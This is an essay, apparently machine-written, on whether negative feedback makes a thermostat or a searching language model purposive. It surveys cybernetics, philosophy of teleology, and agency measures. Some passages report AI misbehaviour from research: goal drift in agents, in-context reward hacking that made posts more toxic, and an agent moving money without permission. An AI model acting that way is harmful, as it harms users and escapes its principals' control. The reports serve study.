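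Wang and colleagues describe goal drift, in which the reference value changes during a long task as the model settles for consistency with its recent text. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured this drift by giving models a goal and then exposing them to competing objectives. All the models drifted to some extent, although the best kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift increased as longer contexts made the models more likely to continue patterns in the text. A model that has drifted may still correct its errors, but it measures them against a different goal from the one it was given.

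A feedback loop can reduce the error it measures and still cause harm it doesn't measure. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that rewrote social media posts to attract more engagement. With each round of feedback, the posts became more engaging and more toxic. In another example, a model that is supposed to pay a bill receives an error message because the account is short of money, and it moves money from another account without permission. Both models reduce the error they can detect. In Powers's terms, engagement and payment are the controlled quantities, while the toxicity and the unauthorised transfer are side effects that nothing in the loop opposes.

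### How often correction occurs

No single rate covers all these cases. The most direct estimate comes from Kaynar and colleagues, whose systems recovered from a broken tool in 19% to 68% of runs, but most of their tools were not search engines. Whether a searching model corrects its course depends mainly on whether the fault is visible. Models usually detect an error message. Many respond to an irrelevant page, though some respond by giving up. They seldom reject a false page unless they could already answer correctly without it or another source contradicts it.

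Correction also requires that the right passage reach the context and that the model then stop searching. Qwen3.5 usually stopped and Nemotron often did not, although the two are similar in size and ran in the same loop. The result of Powers's test therefore applies to the particular model and disturbance tested. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small or open models, and stronger ones may well correct themselves more often.

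## What does the feedback criterion misclassify?

A searching model that replaces a failed query can meet the feedback criterion even on the narrow reading, but so can a thermostat with its furnace. If a thermostat has no purpose, the criterion misclassifies it as purposive. The criterion may also exclude some purposive behavior, because people often act for a purpose without correcting anything along the way.

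### Thermostats, governors and float valves

The thermostat is the most familiar doubtful case, but Watt's governor and the toilet cistern are others. The governor has two weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. In the cistern, a float rises with the water and shuts the inlet when the tank is full. Each device senses a quantity and acts to bring it closer to a set value, so both meet the feedback criterion, though few people would say that a cistern is trying to do anything.

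Philosophers discussed such devices long before 1943. Ralph Barton Perry used the thermostat and the governor as examples in a 1917 article on purpose, as Richard Taylor pointed out in his exchange with Rosenblueth and Wiener.

One response is to treat the thermostat as a counterexample. John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), argued that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. The same argument works against the feedback criterion if it is equally obvious that thermostats have no purposes.

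Searle was answering John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who thought we should give up the intuition. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy ascribed to a thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and one goal, that it should be all right. He agreed that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but he thought the simplest case shows most clearly what it means to ascribe a belief to anything. He compared this to including 0 and 1 in the number system, even though we would hardly need numbers if we only counted sets with one member or none.

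Which response is better depends on what "purpose" means. If it is a technical term for behaviour under negative feedback, intuitions about thermostats are irrelevant, but calling a searching model purposive means only that feedback controls it. If the word keeps its ordinary meaning, calling the model purposive is a more interesting claim, but the thermostat is a real problem. Rosenblueth and colleagues cannot simply choose the technical sense, because they based the concept of purpose on people's awareness of their own voluntary actions.

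### Running down

The philosopher Hans Jonas objected to an earlier step in the definition, which treats a goal as just a final condition. In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), he argued that this would make running down the goal of every process. Rosenblueth and colleagues offered the clock as a machine without a final condition, but even a clock stops unless someone winds it. By the same standard, a hot cup of coffee would have the goal of cooling to room temperature.

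The numbers for the house look much like those for the heater. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside and the house loses a tenth of the difference every hour. Its temperature falls from 20 degrees to 18, then to 16.2, and so on, by this rule:

next difference = (1 − 0.1) × present difference

This is the heater's rule with a gain of 0.1 and the outdoor temperature as the reference value. Someone with only the temperature readings could describe the house as seeking 0 degrees.

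A cooling house meets the requirement that an object supply its own energy, because the heat that leaves it was stored inside. It also ends in a definite relation to something else, since it reaches the temperature of the air outside. If "signals from the goal" can mean any influence, the cold air counts as a signal, and the house meets all four conditions for teleological behaviour.

Jonas distinguished between a force that moves an object and a signal that steers it. The sun's pull directly changes a planet's motion. The sound of a ship is far too weak to move a torpedo, but the torpedo's sensor detects it and the controls use it to set the rudder while a motor drives the torpedo forward. The cooling house is like the planet, because the difference in temperature drives the heat out directly. Feedback control, properly understood, requires a signal that steers, so it excludes the cooling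 house and most other processes that merely run down.

Jonas denied that steering gives a torpedo a purpose of its own. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), he held that the reality of purpose rests on living beings' own experience, not on scientific explanation.

### A marble in a bowl

The planet is an easy case because it doesn't correct its course, and if something knocks it, it takes up a new orbit. But a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* uses the marble and a swinging pendulum as examples of things that pass the usual tests for maintaining a state against disturbance, although nobody would think they have goals.

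Suppose the bowl is full of thick syrup, and the marble covers half the remaining distance to the bottom every second. If it starts 5 centimetres away, it will be 2.5 centimetres away after one second and 1.25 after two. These are the same numbers as the heater's errors at a gain of 0.5. A steady push that moves the marble 1 centimetre a second will leave it 2 centimetres from the bottom, just as the draught left the room 2 degrees too cold. So we can't tell the marble from the heater by the record of errors alone.

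A torpedo that follows sound can be misled by a false signal, but a marble settling in a bowl has to be moved by force. A recording of a ship's engine will draw the torpedo away from the ship, although the loudspeaker could never push it. To change where the marble settles, an observer has to tilt the bowl or keep pushing. A compass needle is less obvious, since a small magnet will turn it away from north and a sailor may say that the magnet has misled it. But unlike the recording, the magnet works by force.

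| System | After a knock | Source of the main force or power | How to divert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | Takes up a new orbit | The sun's gravity | Pull it with another heavy body |
| Marble in a bowl | Returns to the bottom | Gravity | Tilt the bowl or push the marble |
| Compass needle | Returns to north | The earth's magnetic field | Turn it with another magnet |
| Float valve and cistern | Refills to the set level | Pressure in the water supply | Prop up the float |
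| Governor and steam engine | Returns close to the set speed | Steam | Hold the arms out |
| Thermostat and furnace | Returns close to the set temperature | Fuel | Hold a candle under the thermometer |
| Torpedo guided by sound | Turns back towards the ship | Its own motor | Play a recording of a ship |

The float valve is a mixed case, because the water whose level it measures also lifts the float. But pressure in the supply pipe drives the flow, and holding the float up with a piece of wire will leave the cistern half empty. The float therefore controls the flow without powering it. A searching model belongs with the torpedo, since a false page can change its next query without supplying any of the energy that produces the query.

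Bedau discusses another attempt to exclude the marble, by the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who pointed out that once a governor is uncoupled from its engine, any engine speed can occur with any position of the arms. The link between the two comes from how people arranged the parts, not from a law of nature. Bedau replies that the marble also depends on an arrangement, because it stops returning to the bottom if someone shatters the bowl. He is right, but uncoupling the governor removes only the signal that controlled the engine and leaves all its steam, whereas shattering the bowl removes the surface that pushed the marble back. The marble never had a separate signal.

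Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted the compass needle as purposeful in 1950. Bedau gives two reasons not to accept the marble as well. The first is that almost everything that settles would then have a goal, so the concept would no longer distinguish anything. Nagel had conceded this. The second is that a faulty system would have the wrong goal. If a fault held a thermostat at 30 degrees, its goal would be 30, and nobody could say that it was failing to reach 20.

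Someone who accepts McCarthy's position can grant a thermostat a minimal purpose and still deny one to a marble, because only the thermostat uses a signal to direct a separate supply of power. With this requirement, the criterion still counts thermostats, governors and float valves as purposive, but it excludes far more than critics of the thermostat example usually acknowledge.

### Success without correction

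The feedback criterion also excludes behaviour that most people would call purposive. On the narrow reading, it excludes the snake's strike, for example. Rosenblueth and colleagues still called the strike purposeful, so the objection applies only to someone who makes feedback the test of purpose itself.

Similarly, a pianist may play a run too fast for the sound of one note to alter the next, but she still means to play that tune. Rosenblueth and colleagues observed that continuous feedback is more effective than uncorrected action, "particularly when the goal is not stationary". When the goal stays still and the actor knows where it is, feedback may add very little. The timer that matched a steady draught even did better than the feedback heater.

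On the narrow reading, a weaker searching model can count as purposive when a more capable one does not. Suppose a user asks whether the Brooklyn Bridge or the Eiffel Tower opened first. A capable model could send two queries together, read that the bridge opened in 1883 and the tower in 1889, and answer. A weaker model might search for "first bridge tower opening", get a page about London, and then search for each structure by name. Only the weaker model corrects its course, so only its search meets the criterion. Better planning leaves less to correct, so the criterion can misclassify a well-planned search as lacking purpose.

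A natural repair is to ask whether the capable model would have reworded its query if the first search had failed. If so, feedback was available to control its behaviour even though no correction was needed. An experimenter can check this by damaging the results, as in the studies of bad search pages. However, the repair changes the criterion from a test of what happened in one search to a test of what the system would do in a range of searches.

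Suppose a model with no tools writes a complete program in one pass, and the program does what the user asked. The model cannot run the program or see it fail, so there may be no signal, other than its own text, that would have made it change anything. A programmer who wrote the same code on paper would have had a purpose, even if no one ever ran it. That programmer lacks the same feedback, so if the model lacks a purpose, the reason must be something other than the missing feedback.

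### Taylor's objections and the reply

In the best-known early exchange about the definition, Taylor (1950) objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that its terms cover far too much. Taylor noted that the definition counts any change relative to the surroundings as behaviour, so a static object such as a milestone "behaves" whenever a car drives past it.

He also examined the word "correlation", which Rosenblueth and colleagues used to define a goal but did not itself define. He took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. In that sense, almost any final condition counts as a goal. A stopped clock stands in a definite relationship to the door, the street and the moon, so the definition doesn't rule out any of these as its goal.

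Taylor also argued that it is hard to identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo hits a ship, explodes and leaves wreckage on the seabed. An observer who calls the hit the goal and the wreckage only a result may be relying on what people want torpedoes for.

Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in reply that Taylor offered no account of purpose of his own. They defended theirs with cases such as a car that follows a man to run him down. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes another of their cases, in which someone designs a weapon that turns out to be organised to kill innocent people, against the designer's intentions. The example is meant to show that a machine's goal need not be the one its designer had in mind.

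This is a good answer to part of Taylor's objection. Suppose a navy builds a torpedo to sink enemy ships, but the torpedo turns towards whichever ship is loudest. An observer can discover what it steers towards by moving a noisy friendly ship and watching the torpedo follow. The observer does not need to share the designer's purpose or even know it.

But the answer does not explain why the goal is the hit rather than the explosion or the wreckage, since all three move with the ship. In the same paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener also counted the compass needle as purposive, which made Taylor's complaint that the definition is too broad harder to answer.

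### When there is nothing to find

Taylor also raised a different, longer-lasting problem, that people pursue things that do not exist. A prospector may spend years digging for gold in a hill that has none. His digging is as purposive as if the gold were there, but there is no gold to send him signals, and he cannot end up in any relation to it. Israel Scheffler, a philosopher of science, discussed this as the difficulty of the missing goal-object in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1958–59).

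The signals that direct the prospector's digging come from real things, such as a map or a glint in the rock, but none of them comes from his goal. If someone handed him the glinting stone and it proved to be mica, he would throw it away and keep digging.

Powers's account does better, because it requires only a reference value inside the system. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 40 degrees, but the furnace can heat the room only to 25. The controller still compares its reading with 40 and keeps the furnace running, although the room never reaches that temperature.

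Even so, the thermostat and the prospector differ. The furnace raises the room from 15 degrees to 25, closing 10 degrees of the 25-degree gap between the room's starting temperature and the thermostat's setting. The prospector gets no closer to gold by digging, because there is none. Negative feedback has to reduce the gap, and his digging doesn't. To count it as feedback, one has to say that it would have reduced the gap if the gold had been there, or choose another gap, such as the unsearched part of the hill.

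A system can also have a goal and fail to reach it. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, and swings further off with every correction until it misses. Tugby cites this as an example of failure, which he regards as one of the most pressing problems for theories that define goals through behaviour. He quotes Scheffler's diagnosis that such a theory can ascribe a goal only by observing when similar behaviour took place in the past. An observer can then say that a torpedo was seeking a ship it missed, because other torpedoes of the same design have hit their targets. But past behaviour is little help with a machine that is the first of its kind, or with a kind of search that has never succeeded.

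### The cat at the mousehole

If behaviour can be purposive without succeeding, the observer loses the easiest way to identify its goal. In Scheffler's example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The cat may be after a mouse, but the same crouching is consistent with it being after a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals, and it can arise whenever behaviour stops before reaching any of its possible goals.

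The usual repair is again to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it, so the cat was waiting for a mouse. According to Tugby, critics such as the philosopher Andrew Woodfield thought it obvious that theories of this kind should take this approach. One advantage is that an observer can often test what the cat would do by releasing a mouse, and then a bird.

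Tugby argues that the simple versions of this repair either meet counterexamples or become empty. He compares them with attempts to define fragility as what a glass would do if someone struck it. The cat could provide a counterexample. It may be waiting for a mouse even though it has never met a live one and would run away if one appeared. One could add that the cat would chase the mouse if nothing interfered with its pursuit. But if "interfered" just means "stopped the cat from pursuing its goal", the definition uses the notion of a goal to explain what a goal is.

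Tugby takes these difficulties as a reason to explore the view that having a goal is a real property of a system that cannot be reduced to facts about its behaviour, and he develops a theory of this kind in *Teleology*. One can accept his objections and still use the counterfactual test, because a test does not have to be a definition. For example, striking a glass usually shows whether it is fragile.

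A searching model's behaviour is often ambiguous, like the cat's. Suppose it looks up how many rooms a hotel has and answers 3,000. It may have been after the true number, the number on the most prominent page, or the number that its training would have rewarded. As long as these agree, the search fits all three. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make them disagree, for example by putting an old figure of 2,000 at the top of the results and a dated announcement of the newer figure further down. A single test like this only narrows the possibilities, because a model that stops at 2,000 may be after the most prominent figure or may be searching poorly for the true one.

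These tests can also fail in the same way as the timid cat example. Suppose the experimenter replaces a useful page with an error message, which causes the surrounding software to end the run. The model sends no further query because the change removed its chance to respond. The experimenter has to rule out such interference case by case, since no general phrase such as "under normal conditions" is enough to exclude it.

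### A question with a false premise

The problem of the missing goal also arises in everyday searches. Suppose a user asks a model what year Norbert Wiener won the Nobel Prize, which he never did. If the goal is to find the year, the model is like the prospector, because no page can bring it closer to a year that does not exist.

The model might answer with a year that it made up or took from a page about another prize. It might keep rewording the query until it reaches the search limit. Or it might check a list of winners, find that Wiener is not on it, and tell the user that the question rests on a mistake.

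The feedback criterion misclassifies these responses if the observer takes the question at face value. A made-up year closes the gap that the model can detect, since the context now contains an answer of the right form. Endless rewording looks like the most determined pursuit of the goal, because each failure leads to another attempt. The third response, which is the one the user needs, looks like giving up. It resembles the thermostat that turns down its own dial, because the model removes the error by abandoning the search for a year.

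The classification improves if the observer describes the goal as settling the user's question, either by answering it or by showing that it has no answer. The list of winners is then a signal about something real, who won the prize. Wiener's absence from the list contradicts the question's assumption, and the model reduces that error by correcting the assumption. The third response now reaches the goal, while endless rewording does not.

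This search alone cannot show which description is right, but comparing several searches may help. The experimenter can ask a matching question about someone who did win, such as Marie Curie. A model that gives the right years for Curie and reports the mistake in the question about Wiener behaves as if its goal were to settle the question. A model that reports a mistake in both cases may have a habit of reporting mistakes in questions about prizes. A model that supplies a year for everyone is tracking the form of the answer.

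"Correcting its course" is limited praise for a model, because when a question has a false premise, the useful correction is to the goal itself. A system that held its reference value fixed would never make that correction. A thermostat, for example, cannot detect that nobody wants the room at 20 degrees. If a model revises the question, whether it is still pursuing the user's purpose or has substituted its own depends on whose purpose it was in the first place.

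### "A thermostat passes too"

Someone might conclude from the first half of these cases that the criterion is worthless. On this argument, it means nothing that a searching model meets the criterion, because a thermostat meets it too.

This is partly correct. If thermostats have no beliefs, plans or concerns, then meeting the criterion is not enough to show that a system has them, so nobody can infer any of them from a corrected query alone. But it does not follow that the model lacks them. A cat regulates its body temperature by negative feedback, as a thermostat regulates a room's, and this is not evidence that the cat has no more of a mind than a thermostat.

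Meeting the criterion is stronger evidence of richer agency the more simple systems fail it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 systems in a group of 100 have some richer kind of agency. If all 100 meet the criterion, meeting it doesn't help identify those 10. If all 10 meet it but only 45 of the other 90 do, then 10 of the 55 systems that meet it have richer agency. Meeting the criterion then raises the probability that a system has richer agency from 10% to about 18%, so a system that meets it still probably lacks richer agency.

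How often the criterion misclassifies systems is unknown. Marbles, clocks and programs with a fixed list of queries fail it, so it is not as empty as the argument implies. But huge numbers of thermostats pass, and a capable agent may fail in a short episode because it had nothing to correct. So a single corrected query is at best weak evidence that a model has purposes in any richer sense, and the lack of a correction in a single search is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

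Meeting the criterion does show something more modest, that a change in what the model reads will change what it does next in a direction that suits its goal. When Rousseau and colleagues damaged half the search results, GPT-5-nano offset much of the expected loss and AutoRefine offset none of it. That difference would matter to anyone who relies on the answers even if neither system were any more of an agent than a thermostat.

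## Can a stricter test separate a thermostat from a searching model?

In the decades after 1943, several philosophers and scientists proposed tests that still rely on what an observer can see but require more than negative feedback. Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, lists Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel among the writers who tried to replace "purpose" and "goal-direction" with terms that do not mention purpose. More recently, AI researchers have devised tests that change the effects of a system's actions, and measures that score its choices.

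### Many routes to one goal

Every process ends somewhere, so watching one once cannot show that its end state was its goal. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), therefore asked what the same system would do in other conditions. He defined the variancy of a system in a given starting state as the collection of every set of outside conditions under which it would reach the goal. The behaviour has plasticity if the variancy has more than one member, so that the system can reach the goal by more than one route.

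Suppose the goal is to keep a room within 1 degree of 20. A heater with a gain of 0.5 keeps it there against any steady draught that removes less than half a degree a step. A timer that adds 1 degree a step does so only if the draught removes exactly 1 degree a step, so the timer's behaviour is not plastic.

Plasticity does not require feedback, so a test for it avoids one fault of the narrow reading. A snake can hit frogs in many positions, so its strike is plastic even though nothing corrects it on the way. The same is true of the model that dated the Brooklyn Bridge and the Eiffel Tower with two well-chosen queries, provided that other queries would have led it to the dates if those two had failed. But a marble in a bowl also passes the test, because it reaches the bottom from any side, and the thermostat passes easily.

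In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Sommerhoff tried to define what makes a response suit its circumstances. He called this relation directive correlation. An earlier condition, the "coenetic variable", affects both the circumstances and the system's response, which together produce the goal. The response is directively correlated with the circumstances if, over some range of changes in the earlier condition, the two change together so that the goal still comes about, whereas a mismatched pair would not produce it.

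| | Snake | Thermostat and furnace | Documentary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier condition | The frog's position before the strike | Someone opens a window | The title under which the encyclopedia lists the film |
| Circumstances | Where the frog is when the strike lands | Heat lost from the room | The title that the search tool will accept |
| Response | Direction of the strike | Heat supplied | The title that the model asks for |
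| Goal | Contact | A room near 20 degrees | The right page opens |

The program that always adds "(film)" to a title fails this test even when it opens the right page, because its request does not vary with the encyclopedia's titles. Sommerhoff's relation therefore distinguishes a suitable response from a habit that happens to work, whether or not the action is corrected. The test is easier to pass for a model without search, because the user's question can serve as the earlier condition that determines both the right answer and the answer the model gives. A program that looked up each answer in a fixed list would pass in the same way.

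### Quantities that could vary separately

Directive correlation, as stated so far, does not clearly exclude the marble. A push changes both the marble's distance from the bottom and the force that returns it there, and the two always match. In Nagel's account in *The Structure of Science* (1961), several variables jointly determine whether a system is in its goal state. If one changes enough to take the system out of that state, others change to compensate. To deal with cases like the marble, Nagel also required the variables to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any simultaneous values of the others.

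Nagel's condition rules out the marble in its bowl as purposive but not the thermostat. When the marble is 2 centimetres from the bottom, gravity and the slope allow only one returning force. When a room is at 15 degrees, the laws of nature allow the furnace to be either on or off, and the thermostat links the furnace to the temperature. Nagel makes this point with his example of the uncoupled governor. A searching model also meets the condition, because any query could follow a failed search, and only the weights make a sensible query more likely.

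The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a condition that also excludes thermostats. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he argues that an explanation by goals is genuine only if it unites behaviour that "does not fall under any one mechanistic generalization". A single physical rule covers everything a thermostat does, such as a metal strip bending as it cools and closing a circuit. A searching model, however, may reword a query, open a different page or compare two dates. These actions belong together because each helps to settle the question.

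Whether the model passes depends on what counts as one generalisation. If any single mechanistic description counts, the model fails, because the same weights process every context, but a person also fails, because the laws of physics describe everything a person does. If only short, usable generalisations count, the model probably passes, although that might change if researchers found a simple rule that predicted its queries. Bennett's condition also requires that the system act because it thinks its action is the way to reach the goal, which an observer can't establish from behaviour alone.

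### A system that changes its own rule

All of a thermostat's behavior follows from a rule that a person chose. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted to explain how a nervous system could come to behave suitably without having the right responses built in. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he described a kind of system he called ultrastable.

An ultrastable system has two feedback loops. Through the first, it acts on its surroundings by a rule with adjustable settings. The second responds to a few essential variables, such as body temperature, that have to stay within limits. It changes the settings only when a variable passes its limit, possibly at random, and keeps changing them until the essential variables stay within their limits.

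Ashby built a machine of this kind, the homeostat, from four connected units. Each unit had a switch with 25 positions, which gave 390,625 combinations. When a unit's needle swung too far, its switch moved to another position. Ashby could reverse a connection while the homeostat was running, and the machine would work through new settings until it became stable again.

The same treatment shows the limits of an ordinary thermostat. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that "on" cools the room. A controller with a gain of 0.5 now moves the temperature in the wrong direction, and the error grows from 5 degrees to 7.5 and then to 11.25. As the error grows, the controller increases its output as if that still heated the room, which cools the room further.

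Suppose the thermostat also has a part that reverses the controller's orders whenever the error passes 10 degrees. When the error reaches 11.25 degrees, the orders reverse and the error falls to 5.63, 2.81 and 1.41. This thermostat changes its own rule when the rule fails, so it is ultrastable in a very simple way. But a reversing switch seems unlikely to give purpose to a device that had none.

The modified thermostat copes with only one kind of change. If someone connected the heater to the room next door, reversing the orders would achieve nothing. Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. As Wang and colleagues restate it, a regulator can fully control its surroundings only if it has at least as many distinguishable states as its surroundings have. If a heater has eight possible wirings and each needs a different rule, a thermostat with two rules will fail on six of them. The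 range of failures a system can recover from is therefore what matters, and a searching model, which can write any query, at least has a large range of possible responses.

In Wang and colleagues' version of ultrastability, unlike Ashby's, the slow outer loop revises the region of acceptable states when the system keeps leaving it. For the heater, that could mean accepting any error below 12 degrees, which would count a room at 8.75 degrees as a success. Goals sometimes need revision, as when a question rests on a false premise. But the test for ultrastability should hold the goal fixed, because a system that relaxes its standard has not learned a better way to meet it.

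### Can an observer find the loop?

Tests of this kind assume that an observer can tell where the feedback is. William Wimsatt questioned the concept of feedback in *Some Problems with the Concept of "Feedback"* (1971). One difficulty is that an observer may be unable to identify feedback without looking at a system's inner structure.

Consider an amplifier that multiplies its input by 10, with a connection that subtracts 40% of the output from the input. The arithmetic works out as follows:

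output = 10 × (input − 0.4 × output) = 2 × input

A plain amplifier that multiplies by 2 gives the same outputs as one that uses feedback to do so, so no record of inputs and outputs can show which one contains a loop. If a worn component halves the internal gain of each, the amplifier with feedback will multiply by about 1.67 and the plain one by 1. Telling them apart this way requires access to the parts.

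This is a serious problem for the 1943 method, which excluded inner structure on principle. It is less serious for a thermostat or a searching model, because part of the loop runs outside the device. An observer can hold the thermometer at 20 degrees or replace a search result and see what happens next. She can then tell whether the result influences the model's next query, though not whether the model computes anything like an error inside its weights.

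### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a later attempt to define an agent by experiment, uses almost the same example of a rewired heater. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that connects what a system observes with what it does.

The definition is meant to exclude accidental success. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. An earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of a goal. Kenton and colleagues argue that this definition could wrongly count the rock as an agent, because it considers only what the system actually does.

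Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Choosing left gives it a chance of 0.3. Now suppose someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change should choose left. The change to the ice reverses the effect of an action, as rewiring the heater did, but the mouse changes its rule.

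To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse ends up, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the mouse's policy changes. She then repeats this with the mouse's choice disconnected from everything it affects. If the policy still changes, the mouse was not adapting for the sake of the outcome.

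A similar step separates means from ends. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, which would show that it cared about position only as a way to get cheese. This partly answers Taylor's question of whether a torpedo's goal is the hit, the explosion or the wreckage. The torpedo would go on hitting ships even if hits stopped causing explosions, but if its designers would then steer it differently, the hit was only a means for them.

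Kenton and colleagues reach the same two conclusions about the thermostat. An existing thermostat does not adapt when someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They extend this to reinforcement learning, where in general the training process is an agent but the finished policy is not, because nothing updates the policy after training.

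Other definitions ignore how a system was created. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a world it cannot fully see. By that standard, an observer can interpret even a machine with no outputs as influencing the world. This is almost the opposite of the rewiring test, which considers only what the system would do if its real influence changed.

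### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A yes-or-no test does not distinguish a system that adapts rarely from one that adapts every time. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can justifiably attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

They begin with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how well it meets the supposed goal. For every level of success, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. They then choose the policy π* from this set that best predicts what the system really does:

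score = average of the sum, over all decisions, of [log π*(decision given what the system observes) − log(1 ÷ number of options)]

The second term is the score of a random guess, so the result measures how much better the goal predicts behaviour than guessing does. Using natural logarithms, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

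Suppose a thermostat can only switch the heater on or off, the room is equally often too hot and too cold, and the goal is to bring the room closer to the setting. A thermostat that always chooses correctly scores 0.69 per decision on this measure. After the rewiring, it always chooses wrongly but still scores 0.69, because knowing the goal predicts its choices just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out this property and describe a change of sign that would give the rewired thermostat −0.69.

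The measure also doesn't treat a thermostat as different in kind from a searching model. The maximum score for a decision is the natural logarithm of the number of options. Choosing one query out of 1,000 can score at most about 6.9, and a thermostat can reach about the same total with ten correct choices between on and off. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, which explains why it adds up over repeated decisions.

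Easy goals provide less evidence because more policies would do well by chance. In a test on a small grid, the score for the best policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when the target grew from one square to four. Similarly, an observer would learn little about a searching model from a question that almost any web page could answer. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that scoring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative, since a goal invented to fit that text could predict it perfectly. The goal has to concern something the text affects, such as whether the right page opens.

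### Using the abilities it has

A model may fail at a task because it cannot do it or because it does not use abilities that it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure to separate these explanations:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

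Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would give 16.2, and the model averages 15.9. It gains 0.9 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 1.2, so its score is 0.75. A less able model could build shorter towers and still score 1 if it did as well as its abilities allowed.

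Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, in a simulated world of three to five blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but every reading contained random error, so a good estimate required several readings. To measure the models' capabilities, Everitt and colleagues tested parts of the task separately, including estimating the height of a single block. They used the results to simulate how well each model would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in these tests.

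Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they appeared to fall somewhat short when gathering information. All the models took fewer measurements when estimating a height was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead with an unsuitable tower anyway. A searching model would show the same weakness if it read one page, noted that it should check another, and then stopped.

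The models ranked fairly similarly across the tasks. The ranking also roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a fallen tower, except for the Gemini models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but its performance stayed well below what its abilities allowed. Everitt and colleagues also tried models trained to reason at length, but these were hard to evaluate because they often made up the simulated world's responses, replacing the feedback with their own text.

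These models are old, and stacking blocks is quite different from searching the web, so the scores are weak evidence of how current searching models would do. The measure is more useful here when applied to the thermostat. It defines goal-directedness as effort relative to ability. A working thermostat, like other simple devices, uses its few abilities in full, so it would score 1, higher than most of the language models. After the rewiring it would score below zero, because it would do worse than switching at random.

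### When the search tool changes

The closest equivalent of the rewired heater for a searching model is a search tool that reverses the meaning of a command. This thought experiment would be easy to carry out.

Suppose a model is looking for the politician Adam Clayton Powell, and half the results are about the film. In many search engines, a minus sign before a word excludes pages that contain it, so the model adds "-film" to its query. But someone has changed the tool so that a minus sign requires the word instead, and now every result is about the film. A model with a fixed rule would add "-documentary" as well, and each correction would increase the error it should reduce, as with the heater.

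A model that adapted would remove the minus sign after detecting that its exclusions were bringing in more films. It could also test what the sign does by comparing the results for "Helsinki" and "Helsinki -Finland". Wang and colleagues recommend low-effort trials of this kind for any system that cannot inspect how its tools work. They also want such systems to detect when they have repeated the same type of action many times, which cannot be seen from any single search result.

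The change is much easier to handle if the tool reports it. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents because they would usually adapt if suitably informed that the effects of their actions had changed, and they note that ordinary language makes this easy. We can give a language model the same information in its context, but we can't tell an ordinary thermostat that its heater now cools. The experiments with broken tools suggest that models would adapt less reliably to an unannounced change.

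Even a model without search can adapt to a change it is told about. Suppose a user tells the model that a faulty program will swap "yes" and "no" before anyone reads the answer. If the model then writes "no" where it would otherwise have written "yes", it has changed its action because the action's effect has changed. It could not have detected the fault without being told, since it receives no feedback after it answers.

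### Must the weights change?

Someone might object that none of this is real adaptation, because a searching model's weights stay fixed while it searches. On this view, the model resembles the trained policies that Kenton and colleagues exclude, and only further training could change its rule.

The thermostat with the reversing switch shows what is wrong with this objection. An observer can say that the thermostat replaced its rule with the opposite one when the error passed 10 degrees, or that it has always followed one longer rule that includes the instruction to reverse. Both describe the same device. Whether its rule changed depends on whether the switch's position is part of the rule or an input to it.

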